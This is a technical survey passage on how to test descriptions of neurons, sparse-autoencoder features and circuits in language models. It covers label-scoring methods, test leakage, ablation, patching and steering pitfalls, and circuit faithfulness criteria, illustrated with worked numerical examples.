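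Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how reliably each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones for neurons whose correct labels are known, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, while F1 and IoU reached 0.81, probably because turning activations into ones and zeros discards information. Cosine similarity also did well, but it changes if a constant is added to every activation. Correlation is therefore a good default, and reporting precision and recall alongside it shows whether a poor label is too broad or too narrow.

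### GPT-4's descriptions of neurons

In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and colleagues used top-and-random sampling to score their labels for GPT-2's neurons. GPT-4 predicted each neuron's activations from its label, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Most of the 307,200 labels scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

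In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) retested 300 of those top-scoring labels. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron was active. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the label. Average precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

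The new F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the original scores. Every label in the sample had originally scored between 0.8 and 1, and this narrow range makes the low correlation less informative. The low precision and recall are stronger evidence than the correlation.

Huang and colleagues showed how a faulty label could have scored so well. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original test used five top-activating excerpts, which would all contain "2000", and five random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does. The label would nearly always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about one of the two years it names.

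Some labels were also too vague to score. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" doesn't specify whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. More than 30% of all the labels contained the phrase "related to". When a label is ambiguous, the score depends partly on how the judge reads it. The labeller should settle such questions before the test.

### What newer systems score

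In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), human raters tested five methods of labelling neurons in two image models. The average correlations were low, between 0.12 and 0.19. The best method, which picked a single label from a fixed list, beat two methods in which language models wrote free descriptions. The researchers attribute this to the language models looking only at the strongest activations and writing labels too specific for the rest. Errors by the raters also lowered every method's score.

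Language-model features have scored higher. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports average correlations of 0.57 to 0.71 for autoencoder features in Pythia-160M, a small language model, depending on the source of the text. The components, judges and sampling all differ from those in the image study, so the gap does not measure how much easier these features are to describe.

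Some newer systems set a pass mark. The labelling agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) scores each label on how often the feature is active on inputs the label covers and how often it stays inactive on similar inputs just outside the label. It reports the harmonic mean of the two, but a label passes only if each is at least 0.8. A label with 1.0 on the first and 0.7 on the second would fail, even though its harmonic mean is 0.82.

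### Choosing the test inputs

If a description is scored on the same excerpts used to write it, one that merely lists their contents will score well. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o still reads a feature's top-activating excerpts and returns both a description and a score. *ScopeSAE* compared GPT-4o's judgements with those of human annotators, but a human who saw only those excerpts would miss the same errors as GPT-4o.

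*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a better design. It takes the excerpts for writing descriptions and the excerpts for testing them from separate sets of articles, with about 500,000 tokens in each set. The test set for a feature has up to 50 excerpts that activate it at weak, moderate and strong levels, and 50 random excerpts that don't activate it. It also has up to 50 harder negatives, which are excerpts that activate a similar feature but not this one. If a feature activates only on the year 2000, a harder negative containing "2001" would show that the label "years" is too broad, while a random excerpt about gardening would not.

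Testing a label across the whole range of activations also shows whether it fits more than the extremes. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 10 documents to write each label and 50 to test it. A language model predicts which band of activation strength each test document came from, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual order. But documents that activate the component are far more common in the test sample than in ordinary text, so the score doesn't measure how often the label would be wrong in ordinary use.

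Some components activate too rarely on the chosen text to be tested. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that, in one autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer, an average of 30% of the features were active no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, and 15% were never active. On text closer to the model's training data, those figures fell to 15% and 1%. A tester who drops the untestable features should report how many there were, since the average score covers only the rest.

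### Who decides whether the label fits

Raters' mistakes distort scores more when a concept is rare. In the crowdsourced study, Oikarinen and colleagues found that raters were wrong about 13% of the time. Suppose a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 pictures. At that error rate, raters would mark 87 of the 100 but also about 1,287 of the other 9,900. Only 6% of the marked pictures would contain the concept, so even a perfect label would seem to fit its neuron badly.

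Two raters who agree that a rare concept is present can still be wrong more often than right. If a concept appears in 1% of pictures, Bayes' rule gives a 6% probability that it is present when one rater says so, and 31% when two independent raters do. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined the ratings with a starting estimate for each picture from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. This gave the same accuracy with about a fifth of the ratings.

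Oikarinen and colleagues also changed which pictures the raters saw. If a concept appears in 1% of pictures, a random sample of 90 has a 40% chance of containing no example of it. They instead sampled more heavily from pictures that the activation and SigLIP's estimate suggested would affect the correlation most. They then corrected for the uneven sampling, so that a picture ten times as likely to be chosen counted for a tenth as much. Top-and-random sampling lacks that correction. With 90 pictures and two raters for each, testing one label cost $0.72, compared with about $600 for three ratings of every picture in the dataset. The expected error in the correlation was 12% to 16% of its value.

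Most tests of language-model features use another language model as the judge, in one of three ways:

- In simulation, the judge predicts the activation at every token from the label.
- In detection, the judge decides whether a whole excerpt should activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, the judge sees an excerpt with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the label.

A label that names the right word but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so a tester learns more from using both. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, two language models each write labels and test the other's. This guards against odd wording that works better for the model that wrote it than for other readers, though both models can still misread a label in the same way.

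### Scores that need no description

A judge can sometimes infer the right answer from how the tester built the test. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions. For one set of GPT-2 features, the software marked an average of 3.6 tokens in the inactive excerpts and 1.9 in the active ones. Chen wrote a rule that answered "no" whenever an excerpt had the number of marks that the software gave to inactive excerpts. The rule used neither the description nor the text, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive excerpts) was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges. A version that inferred the pattern from the unlabelled marks scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the judges.

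OpenAI's simulation test had a similar problem. In Chen's sample of 400 neurons from the test, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.16 with the real activations. A rule that assigned 1 to every token in the five top-activating excerpts and 0 to all other tokens scored 0.23, without identifying any word the neuron responded to.

None of this proves that the judges used such clues. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that the marks gave no clue to the answer, the Llama judge's accuracy changed by only 0.001. Chen also did not find that the clues had changed which features ranked highest. But a score of 0.84 is little evidence for a label when a rule that ignores the label can score 0.97 on the same test.

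A simple control is to give the judge another feature's label. On newly cut excerpts, a commercial model called Jev had a correlation of 0.33 when given the real labels and 0.01 when given shuffled ones, so nearly all of its score depended on the label. Chen recommends reporting the best score a rule can get without the label, cutting excerpts so that the strongest activation can fall anywhere in them, and marking active and inactive excerpts the same way. For simulation, the tester should also report how well the judge ranks tokens within each excerpt.

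### How many samples, and how many repeats

A small test gives only a rough estimate of any one label's precision. If the true precision is 0.64 and the tester tries 20 sentences, the measured value will often be off by 0.1 and sometimes by 0.2. Reducing the margin of error to 0.05 takes about 350 sentences. The average over 300 labels is much more reliable, so the study by Huang and colleagues is better evidence about GPT-4's labels as a group than about the label for any particular neuron.

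Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores change when a tester repeats the whole process with a different text source, random draw of examples, labeling model or label wording. For each, they computed the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between features. A value near 1 means the same features score well each time, and a value below 0.5 usually counts as poor.

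| Change, Pythia-160M | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Different labelling model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Reworded label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The average over all features barely changed in most conditions, so the problem would not be visible from averages alone. For simulation and detection, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. The low values for fuzzing after rewording are especially concerning because a paraphrase should not change whether a label is true.

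An intraclass correlation can also be low because the features are about equally well described, so there are few lasting differences to detect. Either way, a researcher who picks the "most interpretable" features from a single draw is picking largely at random. The choices van der Ben and colleagues varied also affected scores more than the autoencoder's design did, so small differences between published averages are weak evidence that one design is better. They recommend repeating the test with several draws and reporting the text, the number of examples, the labelling model and at least one measure of stability.

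### Being active and having an effect

A perfect score on all these tests would show only when a component is active on the kind of text tested, not what effect that activity has, as with the component that responds to "How". OpenAI acknowledged this limit for its own neuron labels.

The same gap affects claims about more important features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, points out that a feature may predict the sentiment of a text, allow a researcher to steer it, or carry the information the model itself uses to judge sentiment. The scores in this section can support only the first claim. Testing the other two requires changing the feature and seeing what happens to the output.

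## Testing a description by changing the component

A researcher tests what a feature, such as the one labelled "the word 'How'", contributes to the answer by changing its activation while the model runs and comparing the output with that of an unchanged run.

### Ways to change a component

| Intervention | New activation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Does the output depend on the component being active here? |
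| Mean ablation | Its average over many inputs | Does the output depend on how this activation differs from the usual one? |
| Resample ablation | Its value on an unrelated input | Does the output depend on what the component carries about this input? |
| Activation patching | Its value on a closely matched input | Does the component carry the one fact that differs between the inputs? |
| Steering | Its value plus or minus a chosen amount | Can more or less of the component push the output the stated way? |

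Replacing a component's activation with zero, its mean, or its value from another input can put the network into a state it never normally reaches. The result may then reflect the network's reaction to the disturbance more than the component's ordinary job. Zero is a normal value for an autoencoder feature, which is inactive on most inputs, but not for a neuron whose activation always stays near 7, and later layers may rely on that constant. Mean ablation keeps the constant, but if a feature is at 0 on half the inputs and 8 on the rest, its average of 4 never occurs. A value from another input does occur, though perhaps never alongside the other activations in this run. Using only one such value also gives a noisy result, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, took replacements from 15 other prompts.

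Activation patching needs two runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the component's activation.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but give the component the stored activation.
3. Check whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

The tester should then patch the other way, from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, because patching in only one direction can miss a component that matters. Suppose two components both carry "Paris" and the model needs only one of them to answer "Paris". Patching one into the Colosseum run produces "Paris", but overwriting one in the Eiffel Tower run changes nothing, because the other still works. If the model needs both, patching one into the Colosseum run doesn't produce "Paris", but overwriting either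 one in the Eiffel Tower run stops the model from answering "Paris".

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) steer a model by changing a feature's activation from a to a + s·a_max, where a_max is the strongest feature activation on the prompt and s sets the strength. They steered a feature for hair while a Gemma 2 model continued the sentence "She saw a". At low strength nothing changed. At a well-chosen strength the model wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess, and at high strength it wrote "hair" over and over. The repetition shows the effect of an extreme activation, which may have little to do with the feature's role in normal text. A tester should try several strengths and report how each compares with the feature's highest natural activation.

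When a tester edits a feature through an autoencoder, the output also changes because of the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which would affect it even without an edit. To isolate the effect of the edit, the tester can add the error back afterwards or compare the edited reconstruction with an unedited one. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues made this comparison when they removed single features in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026).

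### Writing the prediction before the test

Suppose a feature's description is "responds to 'How' and promotes 'to' as the next word". Before running the test, the tester should write down the inputs, the intervention, which outputs should change and by how much, and which should stay the same. The description gives the direction of the change. The model's gradient, the rate at which an output changes with an activation, can suggest the size. If the feature's activation is 3 and each unit adds about 0.5 to the logit of "to", zero ablation should lower that logit by about 1.5.

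Here are some invented results for prompts that end in "How":

| Next word | Predicted change in logit | Feature removed | Random feature removed (average of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | Falls by at least 1 | 3.0 → 1.5 | 3.0 → 2.8 |
| "do" | Less than 0.3 | 2.0 → 2.0 | 2.0 → 1.9 |
| "many" | Less than 0.3 | 2.0 → 1.0 | 2.0 → 1.9 |

Removing the labelled feature lowered the logit of "to" by 1.5. Removing a random feature lowers it by 0.2, so about 1.3 of the fall is specific to the labelled feature. If none of the 20 random features lowers the logit by as much as 1.5, the labelled feature ranks first of 21, which would happen about 5% of the time if it were no different from the others. But the logit of "many" also fell by 1, which the description did not predict. The description is therefore incomplete, and a revised version needs a test on new prompts.

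Comparing probabilities would have hidden this side effect. If these were the only three possible words, the probability of "to" would fall from 58% to 31%, "do" would rise from 21% to 51%, and "many" would fall only from 21% to 19%. The tester would overlook "many" and report a change in "do", whose probability rose only because the logits of the other two words fell. Comparing logits avoids this problem, but adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the output, so McGrath and colleagues subtract the average logit before comparing runs.

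The random features should resemble the labelled one in how often and how strongly they activate. Hoang and colleagues matched their controls this way. In one of their tasks, a prompt assigns labels to pairs of trigger words, and the model has to find a pair in a list and give its label. On questions the model had originally answered correctly, removing nine features that were active on nearly all such prompts cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine matched features left it at 93.6% on average over 20 draws. On a copying task with a different autoencoder, removing the selected features lowered accuracy to 95.7% and removing the controls lowered it to 98.3%, so more than a third of the apparent effect was not specific to the selected features. These results show that each group of features matters to its task, but not what any one feature in the group does.

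### Activity is a poor guide to effect

Arad and colleagues gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that its direction most strongly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score measures how much turning up the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," raises the model's probability of producing one of the 20. They scored 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models.

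In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and few features in any layer scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Turning it up enough made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from the word "primary".

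Choosing features by output score improved steering. When Arad and colleagues kept only features that scored at least 0.9, the average number of promoted tokens in a short continuation rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Random subsets of the same size brought no significant improvement. The comparison is partly circular, because the same 20 tokens define both the output score and success.

AxBench, a steering benchmark that also grades fluency and whether the text follows instructions, is a more independent test. Features selected by output score got 0.546 at layer 20, nearly three times the 0.191 that AxBench's developers had reported for autoencoder features. But Arad and colleagues got 0.293 when they reran the test without selection, so selection itself improved the score by a factor of about 1.9. At layer 31 the factor was 1.2. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature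 Selection* (2026) found a related problem with ranking features by statistical scores. Adding more of the top-ranked features did not steadily improve steering, apparently because some had little effect or the wrong effect.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why a component's activity can mislead researchers about its effect on the output. Suppose two activations are equal on every natural input, and the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it does not affect the output. Natural inputs cannot reveal this, because the two activations never differ on them. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that observing activations and outputs does not determine the effect of an intervention unless researchers can assume more about the network.

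They then compared two ways of predicting effects in four models, on tasks such as recalling a country's language. One used the gradient and the other a straight-line fit between a feature's activity and the output. When ablating a single feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction 91% to 97% of the time and the fit 17% to 35%. Some of the fit's errors were predictions of no change rather than of the wrong direction, because it used only the last token, where many of the features were inactive. The fit also typically overstated the effect of small steering steps more than a hundredfold.

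Gradients can also mispredict the size of an effect when the change is large. When Guo and colleagues steered each feature by an amount scaled to its highest observed activation, the gradient nearly always predicted the right direction. At five times that amount, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size for most features. Gradients take little compute, so they are useful for planning a test, but they do not replace running it.

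In one example, chosen after the main results were known, a Gemma 2 model gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a discovery method had ranked first barely changed that probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, which means this feature had been suppressing the answer.

A feature's effect also depends on the later features it influences, so an ablation that changes nothing on one prompt shows only that the component is not needed for that prompt. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a research note from Anthropic, describes two features that are both active on "green" and both promote words for green. When a model was asked for the colour of grass, turning down one feature changed the answer to "Red", and turning down the other had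 no effect. The second feature's strongest connections led to later features for hex codes, the numbers that programmers use for colours. This suggested that the feature would affect answers about hex codes. As predicted, when the model was asked for the hex value of green, turning that feature down changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

Goel and colleagues then built ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group. Always ranking the right feature first would score 0, and guessing would score about 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only each feature's top activating examples, barely better than guessing. The score fell to 0.446 when it also saw the words that each feature promotes, and to 0.355 when it saw downstream connections as well. Ten groups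 is a small sample, and a score of 0.355 is still far from reliable.

### How consistent a feature's effects are

A description such as "promotes 'to'" implies that the feature does much the same thing wherever it is active. Hoang and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2-2B by removing a feature in up to 64 contexts and recording how every logit changed. If the feature's effect is consistent, the changes point in the same direction across contexts. Of 10,632 features that helped to recall a city's country and had enough data, only 25 met their standard for a single shared direction. Depending on the autoencoder, between 14% and 36% showed some simpler pattern, such as changes confined to a few directions.

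For copying, labelling, rule-following and translation, only 3 of the 239 selected features had a single shared direction. This makes sense for a copying feature, which has to favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. A list of promoted words would misdescribe such a feature even if its job never changed. The description should name the operation, and the tester should work out which word that operation implies for each prompt. Hoang and colleagues studied one layer of one model, and the counts depend on the cut-offs they chose for each pattern.

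Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether a researcher could tell in advance which features will steer cleanly. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured how consistent each feature's effects were across contexts and how many later features changed by more than a threshold. Duan then trained a statistical model to predict both measures from information available before steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features, and tested the predictions on new features and new text.

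| Model | Alignment of effects, predicted clean / messy | Later features disturbed per unit of effect, predicted clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 / 0.54 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 / 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 / 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21 / 0.28 |

An alignment of 1 means a feature's effects always lie along the same line, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The low values for Gemma and Llama agree with Hoang and colleagues' finding that consistent effects are rare. Pythia's values may be high because Duan steered it with only one layer left before the output, which gave context little opportunity to alter the effect. The most useful predictor differed between models, so a researcher would have to refit the method for each one. The method can shorten a list of candidates,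 but the differences between "clean" and "messy" features are too small for it to replace the intervention.

### When other components compensate

Removing an important component can have little effect because later components make up for the loss. McGrath and colleagues found this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, which they tested on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer adds to the answer's logit with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when a researcher ablates the layer and lets the rest of the network respond.

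For most layers and prompts, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a layer did less damage than its direct effect suggested, although it should do at least as much, since it also deprives later layers of input. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. The network's late MLP layers, which process each token separately, normally lower the leading answer's logit, and they lowered it less when the answer had less support. At middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that directly adds 2.0 to the logit of "baseball" would lower the logit by only 0.6, because later layers would restore 1.4.

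The cause of the compensation remains uncertain. Researchers had suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model had been trained without it.

Layers also counteract one another when nobody has intervened. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers added to the network's running total over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. When they strengthened one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction grew roughly in proportion. They suggest that this helps explain why steering often needs an extreme activation. So a weak steering step may fail because the next layer cancels part of it, even if the feature's description is right.

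A small effect after ablation is therefore inconclusive. The tester should also measure the direct effect, record which later components changed, and ablate any suspected backup together with the original component. The direct effect alone is not enough, because early layers in McGrath and colleagues' model had almost no direct effect but large total effects through later layers. Anyone planning to delete a component needs the total effect, since the edited system will compensate too, while explaining an ordinary run requires knowing what the component did before anything had to compensate for its loss.

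### When a patch opens an unused path

Patching can also make an irrelevant component look important. The danger arises when a researcher patches a single direction within a component's activation and leaves the rest alone. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from input A into input B along v gives

new activation = act_B + (v·act_A − v·act_B)v

Makelov and colleagues show the problem in a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden activations are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is always zero, so the output comes entirely from h₃.

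| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary run, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 1, with h₃ patched from x = 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 1, patched from x = 5 along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches change the output to 5, but the second does so by giving h₂ a value it never has in an ordinary run. It carries the difference in h₁, which doesn't affect the output, over into h₂, which would affect the output if it were active. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch seems to locate the information but instead activates a dormant pathway.

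Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone, the model fills in "Mary". To do this, it must track which name came first. They used a trained search to find the direction that best carried this information, once in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and once in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. Values above 100% mean that the patch reversed the preference on average.

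| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The layer's output weights cancel the disconnected part of the MLP direction, so that part cannot affect anything by itself. If the model normally used the information through this direction, removing the disconnected part should make little difference, and patching the whole layer should also work. Neither was true of the MLP layer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks, although "disconnected" is only approximate there and means the part that the three attention heads known to copy the name do not use.

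Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard such directions as reflecting how networks really spread information over many neurons, and argue that Makelov and colleagues' check would also reject good explanations. In the tiny network, removing the disconnected part of h₃ leaves the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along it gives 1.8 instead of 5.

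That calculation skips a step the patching formula requires, which is rescaling the shortened direction to length 1. With rescaling, the patch gives 5, but the diagonal direction then gives 5 as well. The check therefore cannot distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network, with or without rescaling, because the network has a single output, which leaves only one direction once the disconnected part is removed. The MLP layer in GPT-2 small has up to 768, so the check can be more informative there. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in the tiny network, since redrawing its axes could swap the roles of the two directions.

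Wu and colleagues' other objections concern the experiments. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the measure that gave 46.7% can be high even when a patch barely changes the probabilities. For example, if the model gives one name a probability of 50.5% and a patch lowers it to 50.25%, the measure is about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the measure in their original paper, arguing that several components often contribute to the same behavior, so a component that removes half the preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone. In a further experiment on factual recall, they had trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may just force the answer it was trained to produce. This criticism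 does not apply to the experiment with names, which used new names, objects and sentences for testing.

Both groups agree that the residual-stream direction works, and both accept that the MLP patch can shift the model's preference. They disagree about whether that shift reveals something the model already computes. For a description of what a component does in ordinary runs, the checks by Makelov and colleagues are the relevant ones, and a tester who finds a direction by training should also do the following:

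- Train on many examples and test on new ones that differ in wording as well as content.
- Report how often the answer changes along with how far the logits move.
- Check that the connected part of the direction varies across ordinary inputs in the way the description implies.
- Repeat the search after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. Makelov and colleagues still found a direction with a strong effect when they did this, so a strong effect is weak evidence that the trained layer had learned to carry the information.

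## Checking an account of several components working together

A circuit is a set of components and connections said to carry out one task inside a network. An account of a circuit describes each component, but it also implies that the listed components can do the task together and that each uses the others' results in the stated way. The account can therefore be wrong even if every description is correct, for instance because a component missing from the list does half of the work.

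### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The standard tests for circuits come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small finishes the sentence about Mary, John and the milk. The task is called indirect object identification because the right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object. They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others use that signal to steer later heads away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also has backup name movers, which do little until someone ablates the main ones, and negative name movers, which make the right name less likely.

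Let F(C) be the average logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name when the tester mean-ablates everything outside the circuit C. M is the whole model, and C \ K is the circuit with a set of components K ablated as well. Variengien and colleagues set three criteria:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)| is small for every set K of components from the circuit.
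- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, there is some set K of other circuit components for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

Faithfulness here is a behavioural standard because it concerns only the model's output. The whole model scored 3.56 on preference for the right name, and the circuit scored 0.46 lower, recovering 87% of that preference.

An invented model with three components shows why the other two criteria are needed. Component A gives the right name a lead of 4. Component B does nothing while A is working, but gives it a lead of 3 when A is missing. Component D never does anything.

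| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap | Gap after removing A from both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | Incomplete |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| A, B and D | 0 | 0 | Not minimal |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful. Removing A shows that the smallest one lacks the backup. It also justifies including B, since removing B makes a difference only after A has been removed.

Variengien and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer to the model's score than the full circuit did, but it failed the completeness test, which the full circuit didn't completely pass either. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they tested random subsets, whole groups of heads with the same role, and subsets that a search had chosen to maximize the gap between the circuit and the model. The search found subsets on which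 the two differed widely, so a sample chosen without it would have made the circuit look better than it was.

### How the ablation method moves the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested published circuits with different ablations, varying the replacement value and whether they replaced whole components or only the connections between them. Faithfulness scores for the same circuit changed substantially with these choices, which papers often treat as minor details. Miller et al. concluded that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

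Suppose a model favors the right name by a margin of a × b, where a and b are the outputs of two components and the numbers are invented. Component a is in the circuit and outputs 4. Component b is outside the circuit and signals that a name should come next. It outputs 1 on every sentence of this type and averages 0.4 on ordinary text.

| Value that replaces b | Circuit's lead | Share of the model's lead |
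|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0% |
| Average over ordinary text | 1.6 | 40% |
| Average over sentences of the same type | 4 | 100% |

All of these scores are valid, but they measure different things. The last measures how well the circuit chooses between the two names, given that a name comes next, while the first also measures whether the circuit predicts that a name comes next. Variengien and colleagues used averages over similar sentences with three different names, so their 87% applies only to the choice between names and shouldn't be quoted as the share of the whole behaviour explained.

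Averaging over prompts can also hide errors. If the model's lead is 1 on one prompt and 7 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 on the first and 5 on the second, both average 4 and the circuit scores 100% without matching the model on either prompt. A tester should report the spread of the gaps across prompts as well as the average.

### Matching an algorithm to parts of the network

A circuit test shows which components are enough for a task, but not whether an explanation of what they compute is correct. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to test the explanation. The researcher writes it as a small algorithm with named intermediate variables, matches each variable to a location in the network, and makes the same change to a variable and its matching location. If the algorithm is a good abstraction of the network, the outputs of the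 two should change in the same way.

For example, a network might add three numbers, x, y and z. The proposed algorithm computes S = x + y, then returns S + z. The researcher thinks location L in the network holds S.

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on (4, 6, 8) and store the activation at L.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again with the stored activation at L.
4. Do the same in the algorithm. S becomes 4 + 6 = 10, so the output should be 10 + 3 = 13.

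The network's output shows whether L holds S or something else:

| What the output takes from L | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| x | 9 |
| z | 11 |
| x + y | 13 |
| y + z | 15 |
| x + y + z | 18 |

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. It again depends on the choice of inputs. If the second input had been (0, 3, 8), S would have stayed at 3 and the predicted output would have been 6, but swapping an irrelevant location would also have given 6. Almost any claim would score highly on a test set full of such pairs. The numbers above differ by 3, 4 and 5, so every combination of x, y and z gives a different predicted output.

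Causal scrubbing, published in 2022 by Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, uses those uninformative pairs deliberately. If L holds only x + y, its activation on (1, 2, 3) should be interchangeable with its activation on (0, 3, 8). The tester replaces activations that matter under the explanation with ones from inputs it treats as equivalent, and replaces the rest with ones from random inputs. The score is the share of the model's performance that remains. This tests the whole account at once, including its claims about what does not matter. But a low score doesn't show which claim failed, and a wrong account can still score well if its errors cancel, for example if it leaves out both a component that helps performance and one that usually hurts it.

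### When many explanations pass the same test

Some ambiguity is harmless. A network that stores 2(x + y) at L and halves it later would give 13 in the swap above, just like one that stores x + y, and few people would care which label the researcher used. Ambiguity is more serious for a function like XOR, which is true when exactly one of A and B is true. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

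Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on such functions, keeping the networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One XOR network contained 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each circuit had, on average, more than 500 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. Starting from the algorithm didn't help, because several different algorithms passed the swap test on the same network, and one algorithm could match several different places in it.

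Testing on a wider range of inputs does not settle the matter either. Two circuits inside an XOR network can agree on all four standard inputs, but one does better when the inputs are noisy and the other when they are larger than usual, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1). If training never constrained the network's behaviour between the four standard inputs, agreement on those four is poor evidence that the circuits behave similarly elsewhere.

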